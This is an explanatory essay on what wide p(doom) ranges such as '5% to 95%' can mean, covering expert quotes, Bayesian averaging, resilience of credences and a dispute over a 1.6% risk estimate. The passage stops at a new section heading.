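# Stating AI extinction risk as 5% to 95%: whether so wide a range can be justified and what it conveys

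## Stated ranges for AI extinction risk and what they can mean

Journalists and podcast hosts routinely ask people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) how likely it is that AI will destroy humanity. The answer is informally called p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Published answers cover almost the whole scale. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites an estimate of 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun regards every figure as a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

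Most people who estimate the risk of extinction from AI give a single percentage, but some give a range, which occasionally covers most of the scale from 0% to 100%. "5% to 95%" is an invented example, though several real answers come close to it.

### Recorded answers

In a podcast interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released on 7 August 2023, Jan Leike agreed to a wide range that the host, Rob Wiblin, proposed for the probability of "a very bad outcome from AI". Leike was then co-leading OpenAI's project on aligning superintelligence (getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend). He at first declined to give a probability, saying that his answer would depend more on his mood than on any property of the world, and that an accurate figure would require adding up a very large number of possible futures. Wiblin then offered his own guess, "more than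 10% and less than 90%", and remarked that no value within those limits would much change his day-to-day decisions. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too."

Leike was willing to give a single number for a more specific question. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview published eleven days earlier by a podcast on AI risk research, he gave an 85% probability that some version of his team's plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% the year before. He distinguished this from the question on a play-money prediction market, where traders gave the project a 15% chance of succeeding within four years. The 85% does not imply a p(doom) of 15%, because a different plan might work if this one failed, and people could still misuse a well-aligned system. But it does suggest that his other answer was so wide partly because the question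 was vague.

In 2011, Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered an interviewer's question about human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he thought nobody had a good estimate. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of statements that accompanies a book on AI risk, reprints the reply. Compilers of p(doom) lists have since recorded it as "5–50%", which turns two guesses into the ends of an interval.

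The same lists give a range of 5–50% for Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch and briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, but that figure is harder to trace. BGR's *OpenAI's new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023) describes a June 2023 podcast interview in which the host mentioned a researcher's 22% estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, and Shear replied, in coarser words, that it ought to terrify people. BGR reports no range from Shear himself, so the 5–50% is best treated as second-hand.

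Two statements from the autumn of 2026 use single numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that the odds of human extinction within the next decade are over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Taken literally, this is also a range, since someone whose estimate was 11% or 90% could have written it. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay that TIME published on 3 October. He wrote that he was "not claiming precision" and that he meant the figure to show how many fundamental debates about AI remain open. A person who says 50% can therefore be about as uncertain as one who says 5% to 95%.

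| Who and when | Answer | Event | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Maybe 5%, maybe 50% | Human extinction from "badly done AI" | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Leike, 2023 | 10% to 90% | "A very bad outcome from AI" | None |
| Shear, 2023 | 5% to 50%, according to lists | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
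| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date |

The estimate in each row is for a slightly different question. William Leiss and Richard Smith warn in their Simon Fraser University chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, that conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" all vary, and that readers should compare the estimates with caution.

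### Extinction, takeover and loss of control

Each of these p(doom) answers expresses, or tries to express, a credence, which is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction is as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball at random from an urn of ten balls. The number isn't based on an observed frequency, since nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built very capable AI, and two well-informed people can hold different credences without either having made a mistake.

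The meaning of a stated range depends as much on the event it covers as on the person who gives it. Extinction means that no humans are left alive. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over what happens in the world. Loss of control is broader and means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Extinction and loss of control can each happen without the other. People might lose control of AI systems and go on living, well or badly. A small group might also use an entirely obedient AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

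Estimates from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots from human feedback, show how much the figure depends on the event being estimated. Fortune (2023) reported his podcast remark that there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. In writing, at around the same time, he gave separate figures for separate events. BGR reported that he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. If Anyone Builds It reprints two more figures: 20% that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% that humanity has by then irreversibly damaged its future in some way. He put the chance of most people dying because of a takeover at 11%, so nearly half of the 20% came from other causes. Christiano could therefore give 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom) without changing his beliefs,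 and even the 20% is for most people dying, which falls short of extinction.

The gap can be larger in proportion. Liron Shapira asks every guest on his podcast for their p(doom). One guest, an economist, had given 0.1% for total extinction and thought the figure for the collapse of civilisation might have been about 1%, ten times as much.

### Missing dates and missing conditions

Another of Shapira's guests, Justin Helps of the YouTube channel Primer, put doom at about 5% by 2040 but called it "pretty high in the long run". There is nothing inconsistent in that. The probability that something happens by a given date can only rise as the date moves back, and a little arithmetic shows how far. Suppose that a person believes the risk of extinction from AI is 1% a year, every year, for as long as people survive. The probability of extinction within T years is then

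1 − (1 − 0.01)^T

which comes to 4.9% for five years, 9.6% for ten, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred. The belief is perfectly definite. A speaker who holds it, and who has not settled on a period, can still arrive at "5% to 95%".

Few people think the yearly risk is constant. Christiano expected almost all of the takeover risk to fall within ten years of building powerful AI. On such a view, the date matters mainly because it determines whether powerful AI is built in time, so an estimate without a date leaves unclear whether it assumes that powerful AI is built. Let q be the credence that somebody builds superintelligence before a certain date, and c the credence that, if built, it kills everyone by that date. If no other kind of AI could cause extinction, the overall credence is q × c. Someone who thinks c is 95% and q is one in nineteen has an overall credence of 5%. They can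 truthfully answer 95% or 5%, depending on whether the question tacitly assumes that superintelligence is built by that date.

The same arithmetic applies to the two statements of autumn 2026. Some lists make Irving's 50% conditional on somebody building superintelligence, though his sentence in TIME has no explicit "if". Someone might put the risk at 50% if superintelligence is built, and see a 20% chance that it is built and that any resulting deaths would come within the decade. That person would put the risk for the decade at 10%, which is Hubinger's lower bound. The 20% is invented, and Irving and Hubinger may well disagree, but their published figures do not establish that they do.

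A speaker can remove this sort of width by specifying the question fully, for example by asking whether AI will have caused the death of every human by the end of 2100, given that somebody builds superintelligence before 2050. If the answer is still "5% to 95%", the width has some other source.

### Ranges for quantities and ranges for events

A forecast that tomorrow's high will be between 18 and 24 degrees is easy to understand because there will be one true high, and a thermometer will show whether it falls within the range. If the forecaster attaches 90% confidence to each range, anyone can check a year of such forecasts and count whether about nine in ten contained the true high.

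Extinction by 2100 will either happen or not, which corresponds to a probability of 1 or 0. Either outcome falls outside a range of 0.05 to 0.95, but that would not show the range was wrong. The range must therefore describe something other than the outcome, and a listener has to find out what.

Legg's 2011 interview contains both kinds of answer. Asked for the years by which he would give human-level AI a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, he named 2018, 2028 and 2050. The year of arrival is the quantity he was estimating, and the percentages measure his confidence. In effect, he gave an 80% probability that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2050, and the passing years can provide evidence for or against that. In "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", he was unsure of the percentage itself, and he attached no measure of confidence to either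 figure.

The range "5% to 95%" can be confused with the 5th and 95th percentiles of an estimate. Forecasters often report a quantity by giving its values at those two percentiles. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first and a 5% chance of being above the second. A listener used to this may take "5% to 95%" for a 90% interval. But in such an interval, 5 and 95 only identify the percentiles, and the estimate is given by the values at those percentiles. For the date of an invention, these might be 2031 and 2070. For an unknown probability, they might be 2% and 40%, which is a very different answer from "5% to 95%".

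### Readings of "5% to 95%"

A speaker may think that extinction has a definite but unknown chance, and may spread their credence over the values it could have. This spread is called a second-order distribution. Suppose somebody will draw one ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. We can ask how likely the ball is to be red, and also how likely it is that 30% of the balls are red. For AI, the unknown proportion might correspond to an unknown fact, such as how hard it is to give a very capable system aims that people can live with. The chance of extinction is low if this is easy and high if it is close to impossible. Irving's remark about unresolved debates fits this picture well. "5% to 95%" is then true of the speaker if, for example, they have 5% credence that the chance is below 0.05 and 5% that it is above 0.95. It is false if they would be astonished to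 learn that the chance is 0.6. On this reading, the percentiles can match the stated numbers. Someone who finds every value from 0 to 1 equally likely has a 5th percentile of exactly 0.05 and a 95th of exactly 0.95, so their range would express complete ignorance about the chance. It is a separate question whether such a spread adds anything to its average when the event can happen only once.

A range of 5% to 95% can also express an imprecise credence, a state of belief represented by a whole set of probabilities, here everything from 0.05 to 0.95. The probabilities in the set have no weights, so they can't be averaged into a single estimate. Comparing extinction with drawing a red ball from an urn can show whether someone is in this state. Such a person judges extinction more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn that is 2% red, and less likely than drawing one from an urn that is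 98% red. If the urn is 40% red, they don't judge extinction more likely, less likely or equally likely. They still have no verdict if the share of red balls rises to 45%, whereas someone who had judged the two equally likely at 40% would now judge the red ball more likely. The stated range is true of someone who makes comparisons this way, but not of someone who, when pressed, confidently ranks extinction against every urn. Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to have an imprecise credence.

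"5% to 95%" can also mean that sensible, informed people hold credences anywhere between those limits, and the speaker may personally hold a precise one. In a 2023 statement reprinted in If Anyone Builds It, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now heads the AI Futures Project, said he thought doom was 70% likely and, separately, that people who put it below, say, 20% were very unreasonable. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover, in a scenario where transformative AI arrives very soon, below 10% or above 90%. At least one widely read list now records that as a p(doom) of "10–90%", though Karnofsky was describing which views he could take seriously.

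This kind of statement is true if well-argued views in the field extend to both ends of the range but not beyond them. As a description of what experts have said, "5% to 95%" is too narrow, because Yampolskiy's estimate is above it and LeCun's is below it. Whether it accurately describes sensible views depends on the standard for "sensible", which speakers rarely give. A speaker's estimate may also combine their own view with other people's. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was more than 50%, but he usually gives 10% to 20% in public, to allow for other people's views. A range from 10% to above 50% would be a fair summary of Hinton's figures alone.

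A range may instead cover different scenarios or policies. The speaker might mean 5% if governments halt development until the technical problems are solved, and 95% if companies race ahead without safeguards. Each end is then a conditional credence, meaning how likely the speaker thinks extinction is if a given condition holds. Christiano's 2023 estimates for AI takeover vary in this way. He gave 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, assuming realistic efforts to prevent it, and about 50% assuming no such effort. He gave perhaps 80–90% for an eventual takeover if people continued to make no effort indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, which is a problem for this reading because each end of the range is only as clear as the policy it assumes.

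The statement is false if the speaker's credence under the best policy is really 30%, or if the speaker has no particular policies in mind. If it is true, the speaker can still have a definite overall credence. If they give the halt a 30% chance and the race 70%, with no other possibilities, the overall figure is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 68%. Reporting that figure alone would hide how much the risk depends on policy, which matters to anyone in a position to choose. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures for this reason. A person who thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe and a person who thinks it can but won't may give the same high number, and listeners who assume everyone means the former may give up on preventing a disaster that was preventable. Leike made a related point just before accepting Wiblin's range, saying that people have a great deal of influence over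 which way things go.

Some speakers are describing how unstable their own number is, as Leike does when he worries about his mood. Christiano has said that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. If "5% to 95%" means that the speaker's figure could end up anywhere in that range after more thought, it is a prediction about the speaker. It can be tested by asking the speaker again every month for a year, or after a week of serious study. The range was far too wide if every answer fell between 40% and 50%, and too narrow if one was 98%. Day-to-day drift without new information is noise in the reporting, whereas resilience is how little a credence would shift in response to new evidence. A person whose credence is very steady from day to day can still expect a single decisive experiment to push it to 5% or 95%.

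The numbers can also be betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who will buy it for up to 5 cents, sell it for 95 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between has given a range of 5% to 95%. The statement is true if the person would in fact trade on those terms. For extinction this ticket is useless, since nobody would be left to collect, so the payment has to come first. The person betting on extinction receives $1 now and repays a larger sum at an agreed date if humanity still exists. If we ignore interest and assume that a dollar now is worth the same to both sides, a repayment of 1/(1 − p) dollars is fair to someone who gives extinction a probability of p. A speaker whose range is 5% to 95% will therefore take the dollar if the repayment is at most about $1.05, and will lend it only for a repayment of $20 or more. People have reasons to keep such a gap that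 have little to do with their beliefs about AI. They may suspect that anyone eager to trade knows something they don't, or doubt that they will ever be repaid. A wide gap between prices is therefore weaker evidence of a wide range of belief than it first appears.

Finally, a wide range may be a polite refusal to answer. Someone who finds the question hopeless but does not want to seem evasive in front of an audience can name a range so wide that it commits them to almost nothing. Jake Gold, a software engineer, gives a reason for refusing in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), a response to Hubinger's post. He argues that stating a probability implies expertise that nobody has, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton accepts much of this. Scribner quotes him as saying that people who give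 such probabilities are "just making a wild guess", although he also gives one himself.

A refusal to give a probability can't be true or false, but it is insincere if the speaker privately holds a credence of 20% and uses the range to avoid defending it. One test is whether "1% to 99%" would have served equally well, in which case the endpoints carry no information. They carried some for Wiblin, who explained that the risk was high enough to make lowering it incredibly important but not so high that there was no hope, and that he was happy to leave it there. Leike agreed to Wiblin's two numbers in a single sentence, just after objecting to the question, blaming his mood, and stressing how much depends on what people do. His answer could about equally well be a refusal, an unstable credence, or a spread across policies, and Wiblin did not ask which he meant.

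## Whether a range about a single event reduces to one number

On the orthodox Bayesian view, someone who is unsure of the chance of extinction from AI, but finds some values more believable than others, already has a single overall probability of extinction, even if they have never worked it out. Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability and that new evidence should change them as those laws prescribe. On this view, "5% to 95%" is an incomplete report of a belief because it leaves out, among other things, the overall probability.

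### The law of total probability

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns, then draws a ball at random from the chosen urn. In one urn 5% of the balls are red, and in the other 95% are. An onlooker who knew which urn was chosen would give red a probability of 5% or 95%. Without that knowledge, the onlooker has to weigh the two possibilities, which gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 50%.

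The law of total probability extends this to any set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. If a person gives credences w₁, w₂ and so on to the possible chances x₁, x₂ and so on, then

P(extinction) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

which is the mean of the possible chances, weighted by credence.

The value of a single bet on the event depends only on this mean. A ticket that pays $1 for a red ball is worth 50 cents here, just as it would be if the urn were known to be half red. The same is true of the bet on extinction in which the payment comes first. The fair repayment on $1 was about $1.05 at a 5% chance of extinction and $20 at 95%. Someone who gives each chance half their credence thinks there is a 50% probability that anyone will be around to repay, so the fair repayment is $2, the same as for someone who is certain that the chance is 50%. Averaging the two repayments would give about $10.50,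 which is too high.

The spread would matter if the event could happen more than once. If somebody draws twice from the chosen urn, putting the first ball back before the second draw, the probability of two reds is the average of 0.05² and 0.95², or about 45%. For an urn known to be half red, it is 25%. Humanity can go extinct only once, so no bet on extinction alone can distinguish the two states of belief.

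The ends of a range do not determine its mean. Half credence on 5% and half on 95% gives 50%, and so does an even spread over every value in between. But a person who is unsure even of the order of magnitude may think that the chance is as likely to be between 5% and 10% as between 10% and 20%, or between 20% and 40%. Their credence is then even in the logarithm of the chance, and the mean is

(0.95 − 0.05) / ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 0.9 / 2.944

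or about 31%. Someone who applies the same reasoning to the chance of survival gets 31% for survival, and so 69% for extinction. If the two figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the spread, its mean can be anything from about 9% to about 91%. A listener who hears only "5% to 95%" therefore can't recover the speaker's overall probability.

The argument requires weights for the possible chances, and some philosophers deny that a rational person must have them. It also requires a clear meaning for "the chance of extinction", which is harder to give for a single event than for drawing a ball from an urn. A credence of 50% can be split in many ways. If we divide the possible futures by whether people survive, the chance of extinction is 0% in half of them and 100% in the other half. If we divide them by how hard it is to align AI, the chance might be 5% if it is easy and 95% if it is hard.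 If we divide them by tomorrow's weather in Lisbon, the chance is 50% whatever the weather. All three descriptions can be true of the same person, and the mean is 50% in each, but the range is 0% to 100% in the first and has no width in the last. Someone who gives a range of possible chances therefore has to say which unknown fact those chances depend on.

### What the spread adds

Two people can have the same overall probability and respond very differently to the same evidence. Person A thinks it equally likely that alignment is easy and the risk of extinction is 5%, or that alignment is hard and the risk is 95%. Person B is sure the risk is 50%, because B thinks survival depends on something as unpredictable as a coin toss, however hard alignment is. Both give extinction an overall probability of 50%.

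Researchers then run a test, and the result is nine times as probable if alignment is hard as if it is easy, which is a likelihood ratio of 9. Using Bayes' rule, A multiplies the odds on "hard" by this ratio, which moves them from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. A's credence in extinction rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. An equally strong result in the other direction would have lowered it to 14%. B learns just as much about alignment, but B's credence in extinction stays at 50%.

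B's credence is more resilient than A's. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. For A, this starts at 0.25. If A found out for certain whether alignment was easy or hard, p would become 5% or 95%, and the measure would fall to 0.0475 in either case, removing 81% of A's uncertainty about extinction. For B the figure is zero, and for other spreads between 5% and 95% it is between zero and 81%.

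| Spread of credence over possible chances | Overall probability | Uncertainty removed, on average, by learning the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Half on 5%, half on 95% (person A) | 50% | 81% |
| Even from 5% to 95% | 50% | 27% |
| Even in the logarithm, from 5% to 95% | 31% | 28% |
| All on 50% (person B) | 50% | None |

Three of these people could truthfully say "5% to 95%", but research into the difficulty of alignment could settle most of the question for only one of them. For the other two, most of the uncertainty would remain even if they knew the chance exactly. The range therefore determines neither the mean nor how resilient a credence is.

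### Weight of evidence and Popper's paradox

In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes drew a related distinction between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the argument for it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, he wrote, but either way it increases the weight. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defines weight as the quantity of relevant evidence in the premises and notes that philosophers have no agreed way to measure it.

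The standard illustration uses two coins. In a talk quoted in *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines one coin that someone has tossed a million times and another that nobody has tested. Her credence that the next toss will land heads is 0.5 for both, but the first credence is resilient and the second is fragile, meaning that new evidence would change the second much more. Suppose a person starts with credence spread evenly over every possible bias of a coin. If they see one toss land heads, their credence in heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 67%. If they have already seen a hundred tosses, half of them heads, one more head raises it from 50% to only 50.5%.

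Karl Popper thought that cases like this were a serious problem for anyone who treats probability as degree of belief. Suppose the probability of heads for an untested coin is 50%. A report then shows that almost exactly half of an enormous number of tosses were heads. This is about as good as evidence about the coin could be, yet the probability of heads on the next toss is still 50%. If evidence is relevant only when it changes a probability, the report seems irrelevant. Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence.

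Bayesians answer that the report does change probabilities, though not the one Popper looked at. Before it arrives, a person with an even spread over the coin's possible biases gives about a 10% probability to getting between 450 and 550 heads in the next thousand tosses. Afterwards they give it about 99.9%. The report also changes how they would respond to a run of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this as the reply open to someone who wants to keep precise credences. On this view, the weight of the evidence shows up in the person's conditional probabilities, meaning what they would believe after learning further things.

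Peden answers Popper differently, developing a proposal from the philosopher Henry Kyburg that measures the weight of evidence by how imprecise the probability is. The untested coin would have a wide interval and the tested coin a narrow one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar suggestion from the statistician Peter Walley has trouble with conflicting evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, we have more evidence than before they spoke, but the interval may be no narrower.

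Resilience isn't a perfect measure of weight either. Suppose B discovers that the argument for a coin-toss future was mistaken and that the outcome depends entirely on how hard alignment is. B now has more evidence but, like A, has a credence that the next experiment could move a long way in either direction. So someone who has hardly thought about AI may have a wide spread, and so may someone who has studied it for years and learned exactly what remains unknown.

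Resilience also can't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin. If the stake and the prize are the same, both bets have the same expected value, so orthodox theory gives no reason to prefer either. Someone could add a rule that favours bets on resilient probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would depart from orthodoxy as much as giving up precise credences would.

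### Stating a number and its resilience

If a range leaves out both the mean and the resilience, a speaker could state those instead, as Gregory Lewis recommends in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020). He thinks a person whose best guess is 0.37, but who is very unsure of it, should say 0.37 and add how far they would expect the figure to move, rather than say "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely".

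Lewis does that in two ways. For a quantity that somebody will eventually measure, the speaker can give an ordinary interval, such as a height of 165 cm with a 95% interval of 130 to 190 cm. For the probability of a single event, which nobody can look up afterwards, the speaker can compare the estimate with what a better-informed judge would say. That judge may be the speaker after more work, as in "12%, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by 6%". It may also be a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments. For example, Lewis gives a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan, with a 95% interval of 0% to 45% for what the typical superforecaster would say.

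In this form, A would report "50%, but I'd go to 5% or 95% if I found out how hard alignment is", and B would report "50%, and I can't think of anything that would change my mind". Irving's published 50% partly follows this form. His remark about open debates suggests he is more like A than B, but he didn't say how much their outcome would change his estimate.

Much of Lewis's post defends precise figures against the charge that the extra digits are meaningless. He relies on studies of forecasting tournaments that used the Brier score, a penalty based on the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. When researchers rounded forecasts into seven bins, scores got significantly worse for everyone, even mediocre forecasters. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly hurt only the superforecasters, and rounding to the nearest 5% did no detectable harm to anyone. Lewis suspects that finer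 rounding does a little harm that the studies were too small to detect. He also argues that errors build up when people multiply rounded figures, since rounding 12% down to 10% throws a calculation off by a sixth.

This is good evidence for questions that resolve within months or years and resemble ones the forecasters have answered before. It is much weaker evidence that the second digit of anyone's p(doom) contains information. But the case for stating resilience doesn't depend on that digit being informative. A speaker can say "about 50%, and a year's research could easily take me below 10% or above 90%" without claiming to tell 50% from 53%.

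Several readers of the post worried that a figure like 12.4% suggests expertise in ordinary conversation. A listener may therefore trust a novice who gives decimals over an expert who says "maybe one in ten", and may forget the qualification about further work. Others found ranges more convenient. One reader used "30–50%" to mean an 80% interval for the credence they would reach after more thought, which is compatible with having a precise credence now. This use of a range is close to what Lewis wants, provided listeners know what the range means and how much further thought the speaker has in mind.

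How far people expect their estimates to move depends on how much more thinking they do and what prompts it. A person may expect their p(doom) to change by two points after an hour of reflection, by forty after ten years of AI research, and temporarily by ten after an argument with a friend. A statement of resilience is vague unless the person specifies which of these they mean. It is also a forecast, and someone with well-judged probabilities may be bad at predicting how those probabilities will change. Lewis counts it as an advantage that people can check such forecasts by doing the five hours of work and seeing how far their estimates moved.

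### Limits on future changes of mind

If a range describes where a speaker's credence might go, the laws of probability require the expected change, averaged over the possible outcomes and weighted by their probability, to be zero. Joe Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that a rational person can still predict the direction in which new evidence will move them, although people often deny this on the grounds that the person could make the change now. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, should be 99% sure that their credence will rise by one percentage point. There is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, and the two possibilities cancel out.

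The same thing can happen with a range of 5% to 95%. Suppose a person gives 90% credence to alignment being easy, with a 5% risk of extinction, and 10% to it being hard, with a 95% risk. Their overall estimate of extinction risk is 14%. If they are about to learn the answer, there is a 90% chance that their estimate will fall by 9 points and a 10% chance that it will rise by 81. Unlike Person A, who starts in the middle, they can predict the direction of the change with confidence, even though the expected change is zero.

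A person should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their credence will become x times as large. Otherwise, their average expected future credence would exceed their present one, even if it fell to zero in every other case. Someone whose p(doom) is 5% can thus give at most a 5.3% chance to ever reaching 95%. For them, "5% to 95%" may describe what is conceivable, but not two outcomes they seriously expect. Carlsmith applies the rule at both extremes. A sceptic at 0.00002% should see at most a 0.01% chance of ever going above 0.2%, and a pessimist at 99.99% should see less than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

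He thinks that many people, himself included, have broken these rules without noticing. In a report on AI risk, he had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that somebody would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% once such systems exist. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, so he concluded that his 5% had been too low.

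His worked example concerns GPT-6, then still hypothetical. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. By the law of total probability, their probability of doom today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If they say 10% today because the danger doesn't feel real yet, they are ignoring a reaction they could have predicted.

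A long run of changes in the same direction may still be reasonable. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* discusses the complaint that people whose credence in serious AI risk rises for years should have noticed the trend and made the whole change at once. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, where such a person has done nothing wrong. Someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and thinks any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down the river will say so. They expect to see no sign, so they expect their estimate to rise to 10%, although they also expect to survive. A person who thinks powerful AI is likely and probably safe is in much the same position. They should expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches,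 but a missing sign can't explain a jump from 8% to 50%.

A credence can also barely move until the event happens. A reply to *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes someone whose p(doom) is 50% because they spread the danger evenly over the next ten years and see none after that. In a typical week their figure changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the only large jump comes if doom occurs. Their credence looks resilient for the whole decade without much weight of evidence behind it.

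All these limits assume that the speaker trusts their future self. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. That person shouldn't raise their estimate now. Day-to-day swings, such as those Christiano reports in his own estimates, are also no reason to change an estimate in advance, since nobody has learned anything from them.

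### The 1.6% estimate and the dispute over averaging

Taking the right average can make a large difference, as a dispute from 2022 shows. The health economist Alex Bates entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making body. The fund had put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if somebody invented artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in every area). Bates argued that analysts had neglected their uncertainty about the steps leading to catastrophe, and that accounting for it lowered the estimate to about 1.6%.

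The essay borrowed six steps from Carlsmith's report and asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each one was, given that the earlier ones had happened. Their average answers were as follows:

- People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it: 97%.
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive: 73%.
- Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task: 63%.
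- The AI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage: 85%.
- Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 57%.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 87%.

Multiplied together, these come to 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. Bates copied this method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when there are so many stars.

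About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. The results were lopsided because a single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise it. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of these results, calculated by converting each probability into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the root that matches the number of results, and converting the answer back into a probability.

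Readers objected that this is the wrong average for finding a person's credence. If the simulations represent worlds we might live in, as the essay says, then the law of total probability requires the ordinary mean, which is about 9.65% for the same 5,000 results. Bates's own figures rule out 1.6%, because a 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50% contributes at least 2.5 percentage points by itself.

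To see where the effect comes from, suppose catastrophe needs only two steps, and each independently has a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, and the geometric method gives about 12.5%. But the ordinary mean is 25%, the same as if each step were simply called 50% and the uncertainty ignored. As long as the steps are independent, uncertainty about each one changes the spread of the products but not their mean. The same holds for the survey. Bates had also used the geometric method to average the answers to each step, which raised those averages because most of the answers were high. With ordinary averages, the six steps multiply to about 9.7%, almost the same as the mean of the simulations. The apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the method of averaging.

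The comparison with the Fermi paradox also fails here. Bates quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander in which God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. An average can be a poor guide to a quantity such as the number of civilisations in a particular case, but extinction is an event, and averaging its possible chances gives its probability.

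Some people defend the geometric mean as a way to combine forecasts from different people, and one could treat the 5,000 results as the opinions of imaginary forecasters. The 1.6% would then summarize opinion, which is not how the essay mainly presents it. Bates did not want readers to make too much of the figure and regarded the shape of the distribution as the real finding. The essay's claim that we more likely than not live in a world with a risk below 3% is compatible with an overall probability of nearly 10%, for the same reason that three of the four small worlds above are safer than the average. Bates advised spending more on finding out which kind of world we are in.

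The 9.65% figure is not secure either. The simulations treat the steps as independent, and Bates admits that the method is very fragile if they aren't. If the two steps in the small model were always both 10% or both 90%, the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. The method also gives a few very low answers a lot of influence, and the geometric figure rose to about 7% when Bates dropped outliers. The six-step structure also counts only one route to disaster.

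The simulations also probably do not show what any one person believes. Each survey answer was a single percentage, so forty-two people like A would have given the same answers as forty-two people like B. Some respondents told Bates that their credence had two separate peaks and that they could not record this on the form.

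## How weak evidence and expert disagreement widen the range, and where its ends belong

For most everyday risks, people start from a base rate (how often the event has happened in similar cases). Insurers, for example, estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. Nobody can do this for extinction from AI, so estimates come from loose comparisons, chains of argument and opinion surveys. Each of these leaves a wide range of defensible answers, but much of that range is below 5%.

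### Reference classes

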